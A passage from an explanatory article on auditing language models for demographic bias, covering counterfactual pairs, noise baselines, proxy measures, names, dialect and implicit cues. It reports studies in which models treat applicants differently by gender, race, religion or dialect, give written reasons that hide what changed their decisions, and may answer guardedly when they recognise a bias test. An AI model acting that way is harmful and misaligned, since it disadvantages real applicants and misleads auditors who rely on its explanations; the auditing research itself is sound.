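McNemar's test assumes that the pairs are independent. A thousand pairs made from 50 CVs in 20 wordings each are not independent, because a quirk of one CV affects 20 pairs. The auditor should then average the differences within each CV and treat the 50 averages as the data. This can greatly weaken the evidence. Young and Matthews wrote six medical cases of their own, and six averages have only 64 possible combinations of plus and minus signs. Even if all six have the same sign, the probability of a result that extreme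 by chance is 2/64, or about 3%, which is too weak to remain significant after any correction for testing several groups.

### Telling bias from noise

Many papers report the *flip rate*, the share of pairs in which the answer changes. It doesn't show which sex the changes favour. In the invented example it is 7%, but it would also be 7% if 35 pairs favoured each sex. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. When they instead reworded one sentence without changing its meaning, the model changed 14.1% of its answers. Without that comparison, the whole 14.9% could be mistaken for an effect of gender.

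Yang and colleagues argue that changing an attribute also changes the wording, so auditors should compare its effect with that of a harmless paraphrase that alters about as many words. Longer rewordings change more answers. On one medical question, the rate at which the answer changed rose from 6% to 14% as the share of altered text grew from 5% to 60%. Rerunning the same prompt is a weaker check. In their reanalysis of a set of medical cases, 14 of 24 effects exceeded the variation between reruns, but only 2 of those 14 exceeded the effect of a paraphrase.

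The paraphrase comparison can also be too strict, because most of the measures Yang and colleagues use record the size of a change but not its direction. Suppose the word "female" slightly lowers every applicant's chances, while a paraphrase raises half of the applicants' chances and lowers the other half's by the same amount. The changes are equally large, but only the label disadvantages a group. An auditor who suspects bias in a particular direction should test for it and check that the direction holds when "female" becomes "woman" or "Ms.".

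Random variation between runs can also hide a bias. Ul Haq and colleagues tested JEV, a specialised program that returns probabilities instead of text and gives nearly the same scores on every run. It scored CVs marked "female" 0.12 points higher out of 100 than those marked "male", a tiny but statistically significant difference. GPT-6 Luna's difference was larger, at 0.33 points, but its scores varied about eight times as much between runs, and the difference was not significant.

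A report of "no significant difference" should therefore state how large a difference the test could have detected. Young and Matthews use a standard formula, 2.80 × *s*/√*n*, where *s* is the standard deviation of the paired differences and *n* is the number of independent pairs. The formula gives the smallest true difference that a test would detect 80% of the time. For 1,000 pairs like those in the invented example, this difference is about 2.3 percentage points. With 100 pairs it is about 7.4, so an audit of that size would probably miss the bias.

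### What the tests have found

Tamkin and colleagues ran an influential early test in 2023, on Claude 2.0. A language model proposed 96 questions, and the researchers checked them by hand and kept 70. Filling in each question with every combination of nine ages, three genders and five races produced 9,450 prompts. The versions that used names still stated the age.

Their *discrimination score* is based on log-odds. If *p* is the probability of "yes", the log-odds are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and the score is the average difference in log-odds between a group and a reference person, a white man aged 60. A score of +1 raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.73, but raises 0.95 only to 0.98. Near 0 or 1 a probability has little room to move, and log-odds correct for this. The researchers estimated the scores with a mixed-effects model:

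*y* = *Xβ* + *Zu* + *ε*

Here *y* contains the log-odds of each answer, *Xβ* gives the average effects of age, race and gender, *Zu* gives how individual decisions depart from those averages, and *ε* is the remaining error. Simply averaging the differences for each template gave nearly the same scores.

Claude 2.0 was more likely to output a yes for women, non-binary people and people who weren't white, and less likely to do so for people over 60. For race and non-binary gender, the effects were larger with stated attributes than with names. When only a name indicated race, the advantage for Black people was no longer significant. Emotional wording made the effects larger and a formal list of facts made them smaller, but neither changed the direction of the effects.

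Yang and colleagues gave the stated-attribute prompts to two Llama 3.1 models. In the larger one, the word "Black" raised the log-odds of a yes by an average of 1.00, the same direction as in Claude 2.0. But none of the 14 comparisons with the reference person showed significantly larger changes than paraphrasing the prompt did. This test compared the size of the changes, not their direction, so it doesn't rule out that the model favoured Black applicants.

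In *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, a report for the Manhattan Institute, Rozado (2026) asked 20 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to choose between two people. Each person had a document, such as a loan application, headed by a name and a gender field. Every pair of documents appeared twice, with the names and genders swapped the second time. When being chosen was an advantage, the models chose the woman 56.4% of the time. A model that considered only the rest of each document would pick the same one both times, and so choose each sex once. The models therefore chose the woman both times in a larger share of pairs than they chose the man both times, by about 13 percentage points.

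When Rozado removed the gender field but kept the names, the figure fell only to 54.1%, so names alone produced most of the preference. Removing only the field doesn't cleanly measure direct bias, because a label next to a gendered name adds little new information. To isolate the label's effect, an auditor has to remove the names as well. For ethnicity, White candidates were chosen slightly less often when the ethnicity field was present, but this gap disappeared when only the names remained.

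The preference for women also disappeared when being chosen was a disadvantage, as in layoffs or evictions, where the models chose men 51.3% of the time. An audit of promotions would therefore be a poor guide to how the same model handles layoffs.

Some newer tests have found almost no bias. Ul Haq and colleagues tested two GPT-6 models, and neither model's scores differed significantly by stated gender, ethnicity or region of origin. Young and Matthews tested 17 models in 24 configurations on decisions about pain treatment, with race and sex either stated or suggested by a name. None of 1,386 comparisons remained significant after correction, and every difference in rated pain was reliably smaller than one point out of ten. The evidence on opioids was weaker because the first of their two studies could not rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points. The models did differ widely from one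 another, giving the same white male patient the high dose in anywhere from 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the configuration.

Some recent models still have direct bias. *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (2026) tested ten models released between April 2025 and June 2026, using stereotyped phrases and moral dilemmas, and found that gender bias was common but varied widely between models. Bias also varies by attribute. In *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026), which compared eleven models, a person's apparent religion shifted Claude's responses almost three times as much as gender did and more than five times as much as race. Both studies that found almost no bias gave the models narrow tasks, either scoring CVs against seven detailed criteria or answering a medical question in a fixed format. Such tasks may leave less room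 for bias than an open choice between two people, but nobody has compared the two formats directly on these models.

### How the test can mislead

An auditor who discards refusals can miss a bias. Suppose a model declines to assess 40 of 1,000 women and none of the matching men. The remaining 960 pairs could show perfect equality, even though 40 women received no decision. Young and Matthews checked for this by testing whether invalid answers were more common for some identities than for others. If a refusal would disadvantage the applicant in practice, auditors can reasonably count it as a "no".

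A model's answers can also be too uniform to show a difference. On one of the medical questions that Yang and colleagues used, a model answered yes in 99 of 100 cases, so changing the patient's gender could hardly alter the result. The probabilities behind the answers are more informative. Yang and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B short biographies and asked whether each person was a professor or a nurse. Changing a biography from male to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, but it flipped the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than a paraphrase did. Many commercial models don't reveal these probabilities, so an auditor may have to use borderline cases or ask for a score.

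In Rozado's experiments, the order of the candidates could mask a preference. The models chose the first person listed 57.2% of the time when being chosen was an advantage. Because the genders swapped places between the two presentations, a model that ignored the applications and always chose the first person would choose each gender equally often, and so would pass the test for gender bias.

A model may also recognise the prompt as a test of bias, because a line stating someone's race is conspicuous in a short invented case. Young and Matthews point out that developers train models to respond carefully to protected attributes, so a stated label may trigger a guarded answer that a subtler cue would not. The safest approach is to put the label where the real system would show it, such as an existing field of an application form, and to leave out any instruction to be fair unless the real prompt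 contains one.

The choice of which output to measure can matter more than any of this. Sorokovikova, Chizhov and colleagues (2025), in *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, ran three experiments with stated identities. In the first, they told four models to take on an identity ("You are a female") and answer multiple-choice exam questions. Only 5 of 720 comparisons were significant, fewer than the 36 expected by chance at the usual 5% threshold. In the second, the user stated an identity and asked whether an answer was correct. Wherever the difference was significant, the model accepted women's answers more often than men's, even when the answers were wrong.

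In the third experiment, users asked what salary to request in a negotiation. Of 400 comparisons, 111 were significant, against about 20 expected by chance, and the models often advised women to ask for substantially less than men. The researchers then combined the identities with the highest and lowest average advice, and a "male Asian expatriate" received significantly higher figures than a "female Hispanic refugee" in 35 of 40 comparisons. This pairing is a worst case because they chose the two extremes after seeing the results. The first experiment differed from the third in its output and also in giving the identity to the model instead of the user. Still, an auditor who tested only exam answers would have missed the salary gap.

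The direction of the bias also depends on the output. In Rozado's tests, models were more likely to choose women than men, but these older models gave women lower figures than men when asked for salary advice. Averaging the two results into one "gender bias" score could make it look as if there was no bias.

### Why a model's explanation cannot replace the test

Direct bias is a difference between two outputs, and a model's explanation accompanies only one of them. Asking a model whether sex affected its decision, or reading the reasoning that many models write before they answer, would take less work than comparing outputs, but neither can show what the model would have answered if the stated sex had been different.

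Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, compared seven models' written reasoning with the results of paired tests on hiring, loan and university admissions tasks. They applied McNemar's test to the pairs. Where the decision changed, they had another model check whether the reasoning cited the attribute as a reason. They classed a bias as unspoken if no more than 30% of those responses cited the attribute.

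In one test, researchers added a sentence about religious affiliation to loan applications. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed. In one pair of applications, the model called the debt-to-income ratio an insurmountable problem when it rejected the applicant, but said good credit outweighed the same ratio when it approved the applicant. A reviewer who read only one of these explanations would have had no reason to suspect bias.

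A model can also mention the attribute without being biased by it. Grok 4.1 Fast commented on one race-related cue in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. Grok sometimes treated an applicant's background as an advantage and sometimes called it irrelevant to the loan. Only a paired test can show whether information the model calls irrelevant affected its decision.

These results are somewhat uncertain. Language models wrote the altered applications, and a quality check discarded 42% of the proposed attributes, mostly to avoid edits that also changed something else. The model that checked the reasoning agreed with human readers 84% of the time. But when the researchers secretly instructed a model to be biased, their method detected 85% of the planted biases and always identified the direction correctly.

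Asking a model about its attitudes in general is no more reliable, as Sun and colleagues showed with a word-pairing task. Written reasoning is more useful for deciding what to test. If a model keeps commenting on applicants' religion, the auditor can run pairs that differ only in the stated religion.

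## Measuring how much a text reveals after labels are removed

After a résumé is de-identified by removing names and stated attributes, an auditor needs to know how well someone could still recover those attributes from the remaining text. This is the text's proxy capacity. For a single field, such as a hobby or a postcode, it can be measured mostly by counting. Free text is harder to measure because several weak cues in different sentences can add up to a strong one.

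### One feature at a time

Suppose 10,000 people apply for jobs and half are women. Of the 200 who list a women's rugby team, 197 are women, so a reader who sees the team and guesses "woman" will be right 98.5% of the time. Yet the correlation between listing the team and being a woman is only 0.14, where 1 is a perfect match. It is low because correlation is calculated over the whole pool, and the 9,800 applicants who don't list the team are split almost evenly between the sexes. An auditor who looked only for high correlations would probably miss this cue.

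Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, proposes a test that looks for a feature's most revealing value. Sharma works for Upstart, an online lending company that funded the research and has applied for patents on the methods, so the author's employer has a commercial interest in the test. The auditor divides the feature into regions, which can be single values or ranges of numbers, and calculates the group's share of the people in each region. If the highest share reaches a threshold T, the test flags the feature as a proxy:

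T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

Here π is the group's share of everyone in the data. B, the strength of evidence required, is how many times as common the region must be among members of the group as among everyone else. By Bayes' rule, the odds of membership within the region equal B times the overall odds, π/(1 − π). Converting those odds back to a share gives T. In the example, the team is about 66 times as common among women as among men, well above the required B = 19.

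A fixed threshold of 95% would be much harder to reach for small groups than for large ones:

| Group's share of the data | T when B = 19 | B needed to reach a fixed 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.37 | 614 |
| 50% | 0.95 | 19 |
| 80% | 0.99 | 4.75 |

For the smallest group, the test can flag a value even though most people who have it are outside the group. The value is then strong evidence of membership but doesn't identify anyone as a member, so an audit should report both B and the share of people with the value who belong to the group.

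Sharma tried the test on 10,000 artificial records in which 20% of people belonged to the group. Members were concentrated in a narrow range of one feature's values. At the strongest setting, they made up 91% of the most revealing region, while the feature's correlation with membership was 0.02. On the Adult census data, the test flagged "husband" as a proxy for being male and "wife" as a proxy for being female. Weerts and colleagues had already identified the column containing these values as a proxy for sex, but their measure gives the same figure for both sexes, so it doesn't show which value indicates which sex.

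The result depends on how finely the auditor divides the feature. The highest share is π if one region contains everyone and 100% if each region contains one person. Small regions can also produce high shares by chance, so Sharma recommends allowing for sampling error, for example by comparing T with the lower end of the share's confidence interval. If only 40 applicants had listed the rugby team and 39 were women, the share would be 97.5%, but the lower limit would be about 91%, which is too low to flag at B = 19.

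Choosing B requires judgement. Sharma suggests calculating it for features that reviewers have already accepted, such as credit scores, and using those values as reference points. In Californian census data, 29% of people without a high-school diploma were "some other race", a category that made up about 12% of the data. That is just above the threshold of 28% at B = 3, but at B = 19 the threshold would be 72%.

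Lenders often don't know applicants' race and estimate it from surnames and addresses, which makes regions look more alike than they are. Suppose the estimated probability of belonging to a group is 0.9 for every member and 0.1 for everyone else. A region where 95% of people are members will then appear to have only 86%, because 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86. Sharma proposes lowering the threshold by the same amount. This correction fails if the estimate already uses the feature being tested, as when an auditor tests postcodes against estimates based on addresses.

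The test also examines only one feature at a time, so it can miss a combination of features that reaches the 95% threshold. Suppose two hobbies are each five times as common among women as among men. In an evenly split pool, either hobby alone raises the probability that an applicant is a woman to 83%. If the hobbies are independent within each sex, an applicant who lists both is 96% likely to be a woman.

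### Training a classifier on free text

To measure what all the words reveal together, an auditor can train a classifier, a program that learns from examples to predict the attribute. The auditor collects texts about people whose attribute is known, removes the labels from them, trains the classifier on some of the texts and tests it on the rest. This follows the principle in *Localizing Text Anonymization for Trustworthy AI* (2026) that anonymisation should be judged by whether an adversary can still identify people, as well as by which words were removed.

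In *Write It Like You See It*, Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022) deleted words that state race, such as "Black" and "Caucasian", from nursing notes on nearly 58,000 patients in Boston and New York. They then trained classifiers to distinguish Black patients from White ones using the remaining text. The best classifier reached an AUC of 0.83 in Boston and 0.78 in New York. AUC is the probability that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen Black patient as more likely to be Black than a randomly chosen White patient, so guessing scores 0.5.

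Some of the clues were medical, such as sickle cell anaemia, which is more common in Black patients. Others suggest differences in care or in how nurses write. Mentions of bruising and redness pointed to White patients, although nurses should record both for everyone. In one example, adding that a patient's family was "loving and caring" changed a classifier's prediction from Black to White. Yet 42 physicians could not accurately identify patients' race from the same redacted notes, so a text that seems neutral to an expert can still reveal race to a model.

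A recovery score means little without a baseline. Alexander, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters*, studied 8,992 letters for applicants to an American anaesthesiology training programme. They replaced male words with their female counterparts, so that "he" became "she", and trained three language models to predict each applicant's gender. The models were right 61% to 63% of the time. Because 69% of the letters were about men, always answering "male" would have been right 69% of the time. The researchers describe the models' accuracy as well above chance, but it was below this baseline.

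A fairer measure averages the share of women identified correctly and the share of men identified correctly. Always giving the same answer scores 50%. The best of the three models scored 57%, so the letters still revealed gender, but only weakly.

The same imbalance makes one of their fixes look more successful than it was. They masked the words that best predicted gender, including "humanitarian" for women and "combat" for men, and retrained the models. Llama 2's score on a combined measure of performance fell by 15 percentage points. But its accuracy rose to 69% and its average across the two genders fell to 50%, the same results as a program that always answers "male". The retrained model had stopped distinguishing between applicants, but the letters may still have revealed gender. The model that had done best before the masking still scored 56%.

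Language models can also add cues that the original information lacked. For *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, researchers had models write German résumés from 30 real job-matching profiles that did not state gender, combining each profile with 40 names. They then deleted the names, converted gendered job titles to a common form and trained a simple classifier on the remaining words. When tested on résumés from profiles it had not seen in training, the classifier identified the gender of the deleted name in 82.5% of those written by GPT-4o-mini and 87.7% of those written by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Guessing would score 50%, since half the names were male.

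The most consistent clue was *Fachkraft*, a gender-neutral German word for a skilled worker, which the models used more for women. For men, GPT-4o-mini favoured the gendered alternative *Fachmann*, and Gemini favoured *Profi*. Merging *Fachmann* with its female form, *Fachfrau*, hid the word's gender, but readers could still see whether a model had used the merged word or *Fachkraft*. A list of gendered words to delete would have missed *Fachkraft* because it is gender-neutral.

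The classifier could barely distinguish German names from Turkish ones, with accuracies of 50% and 52% for the same two models. These low scores may only show that the classifier is poor, whereas a high score would show that the text reveals the attribute. The classifier considered only individual words, and a more capable one might find patterns in phrases or word order.

### Asking a model to guess

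An auditor can also give a language model the de-identified text and prompt it to predict the person's group. This tests how well the model can infer the group without special training, which matters if the same model will screen applicants.

Tan and colleagues used this method on résumés for 100 jobs in Singapore. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote one base résumé without a name for each job. The researchers added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies to suggest one of eight combinations of ethnicity (Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian) and gender (male or female). They made five versions for each combination, which gave 40 per job and 4,000 in total. One version for a Malay man lists the Malay language, the martial art silat and crowd control at Friday prayers. One for a Chinese woman lists Mandarin, netball and Pilates.

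The study measured recovery with the F1 score, which combines the share of a group's members that the model finds with how often it is right when it names that group. A perfect score is 1. The tested models scored between 0.925 and 0.997 for ethnicity and between 0.911 and 0.980 for gender.

The researchers removed the markers from the résumés one kind at a time to find out which were responsible. Gemini 3 Flash still scored about 0.97 or higher for ethnicity with only the languages left, but 0.13 with no markers. Languages did not help it identify gender, for which it scored 0.47 with or without them. Including activities raised the gender score to 0.77, volunteering to 0.86 and hobbies to 0.98. The model therefore inferred gender from several cues together, as in the example of the two hobbies.

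The researchers always removed languages last, so the experiment shows that languages are enough to reveal ethnicity, but not that they are necessary. A mention of crowd control at Friday prayers, for example, would be a strong clue even without the language line.

The scores also measure how well the models recognise stereotypes. Tan and colleagues chose each marker for its association with a group and counted a guess as correct if it matched that group. Among real applicants, some people who list netball and Pilates will be men, so the models would probably guess correctly less often. The prompt also told the models to guess from stereotypes and to answer "unsure" only if there were no markers. When 32 working professionals in Singapore tried the same task, they scored 1.00 for ethnicity and 0.96 for gender, so these cues, unlike the ones in the nursing notes, were obvious to people too.

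Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, tested whether ethnic background can still be inferred from résumés that all list English as the only language. They wrote 20 base résumés for professional jobs in Sydney and made 31 variants of each, 620 in all. Apart from a control without ethnic markers, the variants described community work, activities and interests that suggested an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background. The cues came in three strengths, from explicit to subtle.

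Nine open models, given the option to answer that they could not tell, recovered the intended group at an average rate of 0.757, so deleting the language field would not have de-identified these résumés. Chen and Xiao point out that software can easily delete a separate field, but cues in prose run through whole sentences and are hard to remove without losing other content.

The average recovery rate hides large differences between cues. All nine models recovered the group perfectly from the most prominent cues, but their rates ranged from 0.086 to 0.690 with the faintest. An audit that used only the most prominent cues would have found no difference between the models' recovery rates. The average also depends on how many résumés the researchers included at each cue strength, so separate results for each strength are more useful than a single figure.

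### Why recovery does not settle the hiring question

Recovery measures whether a model can identify an applicant's background when asked, but the model may still not use that background when scoring the application. Evidence from inside a model has the same limit. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) notes that a model may detect demographic information internally without that information affecting its recommendation.

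Both résumé studies found high recovery, but only Tan and colleagues found clear differences in hiring outcomes. They tested 18 models in two ways. In one, a model compared each variant with the same résumé without the added section. In the other, the scoring test, only résumés with the top score for a job made the shortlist.

When no explanation was requested, the best- and worst-treated groups differed by an average of 6.5 percentage points in how often they won comparisons and 6.3 points in how often they reached the top score. Chinese men most often ranked first. Indian candidates did worst in the comparisons and Malay women in the scoring.

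Some of the markers, such as membership of a robotics club, could have counted as skills. Tan and colleagues therefore ran another comparison with four models, using variants that differed only in the languages listed and jobs that did not require any particular language. The variant associated with Chinese candidates won most often with all four models. The gap between the best and worst groups ranged from 0.8 percentage points for Mistral Small to 13.3 for GPT-5 mini. This is good evidence that the models used the language line, although they may have treated Mandarin as a business skill rather than as a sign of ethnicity.

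Chen and Xiao found almost no effect on scores. When they compared minority candidates with Anglo ones, they could rule out an effect shared by the minority groups as large as 0.13 points on a 100-point scale. This limit alone does not exclude small effects that favour one group and disadvantage another. Their yes-or-no shortlisting test revealed little, because most models accepted every candidate. When models had to choose between two résumés, minority candidates seemed to be at a disadvantage, but this disappeared once the models could declare a tie.

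Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of outcome, since a top-score shortlist magnifies tiny differences. In Tan and colleagues' scoring test, most groups' average scores were within about 2% of the model's overall average, or little more than a point on a typical score of 65 to 70. A difference of that size could still be several times larger than Chen and Xiao's limit, so the choice of outcome is unlikely to explain the whole disagreement. Chen and Xiao also calculated top-score rates, but with only 20 base résumés, their estimates were too uncertain to show whether any group had an advantage.

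The cues differed too. Chen and Xiao gave everyone the same language, which removed a cue that was enough to change outcomes in Singapore. Their base résumés also met all the mandatory requirements, while Tan and colleagues deliberately gave candidates weaknesses, such as too little experience. A small cue is more likely to affect a borderline decision than one where the model would accept everybody.

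The models and settings also differed. Tan and colleagues included large commercial models, while Chen and Xiao used open models with 8 to 36 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). The associations that Mandarin or Malay has in Singapore may have no close equivalent among the activities and groups in the Sydney résumés.

An audit's format can affect its results as much as the demographic cue does. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent five models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, changing only names to signal race and gender. After correcting for multiple tests, they found no significant difference in any of their 36 planned comparisons between groups. In the rankings, being listed first had an estimated effect at least as large as that of any demographic group. Tan and colleagues presented every pair in both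 orders, so a simple preference for the first résumé can't explain their ranking of the groups. To separate the remaining explanations, researchers would need to run both sets of résumés through the same models, with the same instructions and outcome measures.

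## Testing whether indirect cues change the output

Once an auditor knows what a text reveals, they can measure proxy use by again comparing counterfactual pairs, this time changing the proxy instead of the label. The statistics and checks against noise stay the same, but the result is harder to interpret. Changing "male" to "female" alters almost nothing else in a text, whereas a new first name can also suggest a different social class, and a new dialect alters most of the sentences. A difference in output shows that the model responds to something in the cue, but not necessarily to what the cue reveals about the person's group.

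### Names

Names are the most common indirect cue because an auditor can swap them without changing the rest of the text. Many lists of names go back to a 2004 study in which Bertrand and Mullainathan sent American employers matching applications under names such as Emily, Greg, Lakisha and Jamal. *Monocultural Biases* (2026), a study of hiring, uses an extended list by Kline and colleagues, who added racially distinctive first names from speeding-ticket records and took surnames from the 2010 US census. For White men, 19 first names and 26 surnames combine into 494 full names.

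Other researchers set a numerical rule. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) accepts a name only if at least 90% of the people with that name in the data share the attribute. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) started with voter records from six Southern US states, then used a program to pick out names whose vectors were much closer to phrases such as "Black American community" than to the equivalent phrases for other groups.

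Names that point clearly to one group tend to be unusual in other ways. Several of the White surnames in *Monocultural Biases*, including Stoltzfus, Yoder and Hershberger, are typical of Amish and Mennonite families. Names also go in and out of fashion, so Todd suggests an older American than Jacob. In *Validated names for experimental studies on race and ethnicity*, Crabtree, Kim and colleagues (2023) warn that names chosen to signal race may also signal education, income and citizenship, and they recommend names that researchers have already tested on people. If a model scores Lakisha below Emily, it may be reacting to race, class or both. An auditor can narrow this down by comparing names that people associate with different races but similar incomes.

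A short list of names is risky because one odd name can shift a whole group's average. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), which tests how models judge start-up founders, uses three names for each combination of gender and origin. ChatGPT generated them, and nobody checked what gender or origin they suggest to people. *AgentFairBench* (2026) has only five names per group but handles them more carefully. It gives men and women of the same race the same surnames, so a gender comparison usually changes only the first name, and it repeats the analysis without each name in turn to check whether the result depends on any one of them. Less recognisable names may also have smaller effects. Tamkin and colleagues suspect this is partly why their names for Black people had smaller effects than stated labels.

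Törnberg put 200 first names into 211 short biographies and asked 19 models 39 yes-or-no questions about the person. All 19 answered yes to hiring more often when the name was Arab or Black than when it was White, by an average of 7.6 percentage points for Arab names and 3.1 for Black names. But 18 of them described people with Black names as self-disciplined less often, by an average of 6 points. Most of the individual effects were weak, and only 116 of 2,964 comparisons were significant after correction. The agreement among models is also weaker evidence than 19 independent results would be, because they were all tested on the same biographies and names.

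### Replaying real conversations

Invented documents cover little of what people ask chatbots to do. Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2025), in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, used real conversations. The researchers, who worked at OpenAI, took the first message of each conversation and generated new answers to it while varying the user name in the chatbot's stored information. At the time, ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15% of chats, so it often received this cue in normal use. (Xu and colleagues vary user names in a similar way to test personalised rankings.)

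One user had asked for "5 simple projects for ece", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. ChatGPT suggested education projects about half the time when the user's name was Ashley, but only 5% of the time when it was Anthony.

To find such differences at scale, a second model, GPT-4o, compared pairs of answers and judged whether giving one to a woman and the other to a man would be a harmful stereotype. Its prompt did not include which name had produced which answer. When an earlier prompt included this information, GPT-4o labeled almost any difference harmful.

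Answers also vary by chance, so some pairs will look like stereotypes even if names have no effect. The researchers correct for this by subtracting the pairs in which the stereotype runs the wrong way:

H = Pr(stereotyped pair) − Pr(reversed pair)

If Ashley and Anthony both received education projects half the time, each kind of pair would make up 25% of the total and H would be zero. At the actual rates, H is about 0.45 if the judge counts every mismatched pair.

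H was far lower in general use. For GPT-4o mini, the average gender score was below 1% in each of nine domains, including employment, law and health. Story writing had the highest scores of any task, and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored worst of the six models. In a sample of 100,000 chats, the quality of GPT-4o mini's answers did not differ significantly by gender or race. These averages include many requests where a name could hardly matter, such as maths problems, so the scores for individual tasks are more informative.

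The scores also depend on the judge's accuracy. GPT-4o's gender ratings correlated at 0.86 with people's average ratings, but its ratings for Hispanic and White names correlated at only 0.34, so those results are much less reliable.

Swapping a name doesn't change the user's own words. If women and men write differently or ask about different things, a model could treat them differently because of those differences, and Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that their method would miss this. Tests of dialect and conversation topic cover part of this gap.

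### Dialect

In a *matched guise* test, sociolinguists play recordings in two dialects and ask listeners to judge the speakers. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, the preprint of their study of African American English, turned this into a test for language models. Their version, matched guise probing, has four steps:

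1. Take a text in African American English and a version of it in standard English. One pair contains "they be feelin too real" and "they feel too real".
2. Put both texts into the same unfinished sentence, such as: A person who says "…" tends to be.
3. Record the probability that the model gives to each possible next word, such as "intelligent" or "lazy". This is p(x | v(t)), where t is the text, v is the sentence around it and x is the next word.
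4. Compare the probabilities for the two dialects across all the texts, and repeat with other sentences, because small changes in wording can affect the predictions.

The prompt never mentions race, so the researchers called the associations that models made with dialect alone *covert*. To measure *overt* stereotypes, they asked about African Americans by name. GPT-4's strongest overt associations were all positive, but its five strongest covert ones were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". The researchers compared both sets with four studies of Americans' stereotypes, published between 1933 and 2012. The models' covert associations were closest to those from 1933 and were even less favourable.

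Tests of 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, also covered jobs and criminal cases. The models were least likely to associate African American English with being a psychologist, a professor or an economist, and most likely to associate it with being a cook, a soldier or a guard. In an imaginary trial where the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant, they chose to convict in 68.7% of cases when the tweet was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. When the defendant had committed first-degree murder, they chose death over life imprisonment in 27.7% of cases for African American English and 22.8% for standard English. These percentages are good evidence of a harmful association, but they don't show how much dialect would matter with the full case file a court would use, because the models had only the tweet to respond to.

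Hofmann and colleagues also tested what the models were responding to. Each of eight features of the dialect, such as "finna" for the near future, produced the stereotypes by itself, and texts with more of these features produced stronger ones. They concluded that a general bias against dialects or non-standard English could not adequately explain the results.

Törnberg found a similar pattern in newer models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, using 35 pairs of short texts written for the purpose. When an introduction was in African American English, the models were on average 69 percentage points less likely to call its writer educated and 31 points less likely to call the writer hireable. All 19 models showed both effects, but they date from 2025 or earlier, so later ones may do better. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) extends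 the method to ratings on a scale.

The same models had *favoured* Black names on hireability. Törnberg suggests that developers can easily spot a lower score for Lakisha than for Emily, so training may have overcorrected that bias without correcting the one against dialect. This is plausible but untested. The two experiments also differ in more than the cue, because the names appear in biographies about a person, whereas the dialect appears in the person's own words and can make an introduction seem informal. A model might therefore penalise slang in a formal setting from any writer. To check this, an auditor could add an informal version of the introduction in standard English.

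### Practices and possessions

Names and dialect don't work well for every attribute. For example, no name reliably suggests that someone is poor. ImplicitBBQ, a test by Vedula and colleagues, replaces labels and names with characteristics associated with a group, such as praying five times a day. The researchers drew 140 candidates from ConceptNet, a database of common-sense associations, and asked 110 people which group each one suggested. They kept the 60 that people largely agreed on, such as having wrinkles, which suggests old age, and celebrating July 4th, which suggests being American.

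People did not agree enough on any of the characteristics proposed for race, so the test doesn't cover race. Agreement measures only what people associate with a group, and a practice can strongly suggest a group even if few members follow it.

Each question concerns two people, "Person A" and "Person B". In the ambiguous version, the text doesn't contain the answer, so the model should say that it doesn't know. The bias score for these questions is:

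S = (1 − A) × (2c/n − 1)

A is the share of questions on which the model correctly declines to choose. Of the n answers that name a person, c follow the stereotype. A model scores 0 if it always declines or guesses evenly, and 1 if it always follows the stereotype.

Eight open models averaged 0.05 when the text stated the group or used a name, and 0.31 when it gave characteristics. Three commercial models did better with characteristics. Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.10, GPT-5 mini 0.09 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 0.03. But GPT-5 mini declined to choose only 42% of the time, so it was often guessing, though its guesses were not mostly in line with stereotypes.

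In the open models' averages, answers that named someone followed the stereotype about 70% of the time in both conditions, but the models declined far less often when the text gave characteristics. Labels and names therefore seem to make these models more cautious about answering, without making their answers much less stereotyped. That caution may offer little protection if an auditor's system has to choose someone.

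The models declined at least 93% of the time when the characteristic was something neutral, such as having a blue pen, so the format of the questions doesn't explain the result. When the text contained the answer, the average score with characteristics fell to 0.03. The characteristics mattered mainly when the models lacked better information, as in the imaginary trials.

Bias also varied by attribute. The open models scored an average of 0.60 for caste, 0.43 for poverty and wealth, 0.30 for age, 0.15 for region and 0.11 for religion. Vedula and colleagues describe gender as the least affected, but three of the eight models scored above 0.3 on it, so its average must be higher than religion's unless some of the other five scored below zero.

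An indirect cue can also be relevant to the question itself, apart from the group it suggests. Vedula and colleagues removed questions that a cue could help answer directly, such as who walks faster when the cue for age concerns walking. This overlap is harder to avoid in hiring, where a college affiliation may suggest a candidate's group but also bear on their qualifications.

### Conversation topics

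A chatbot's answer may also depend on what the user talked about earlier. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) took more than 34,000 real conversations between language models and people who had reported their age, gender and other attributes. They added an unrelated question, such as what salary to ask for, to the end of each conversation and gave the result to three open models.

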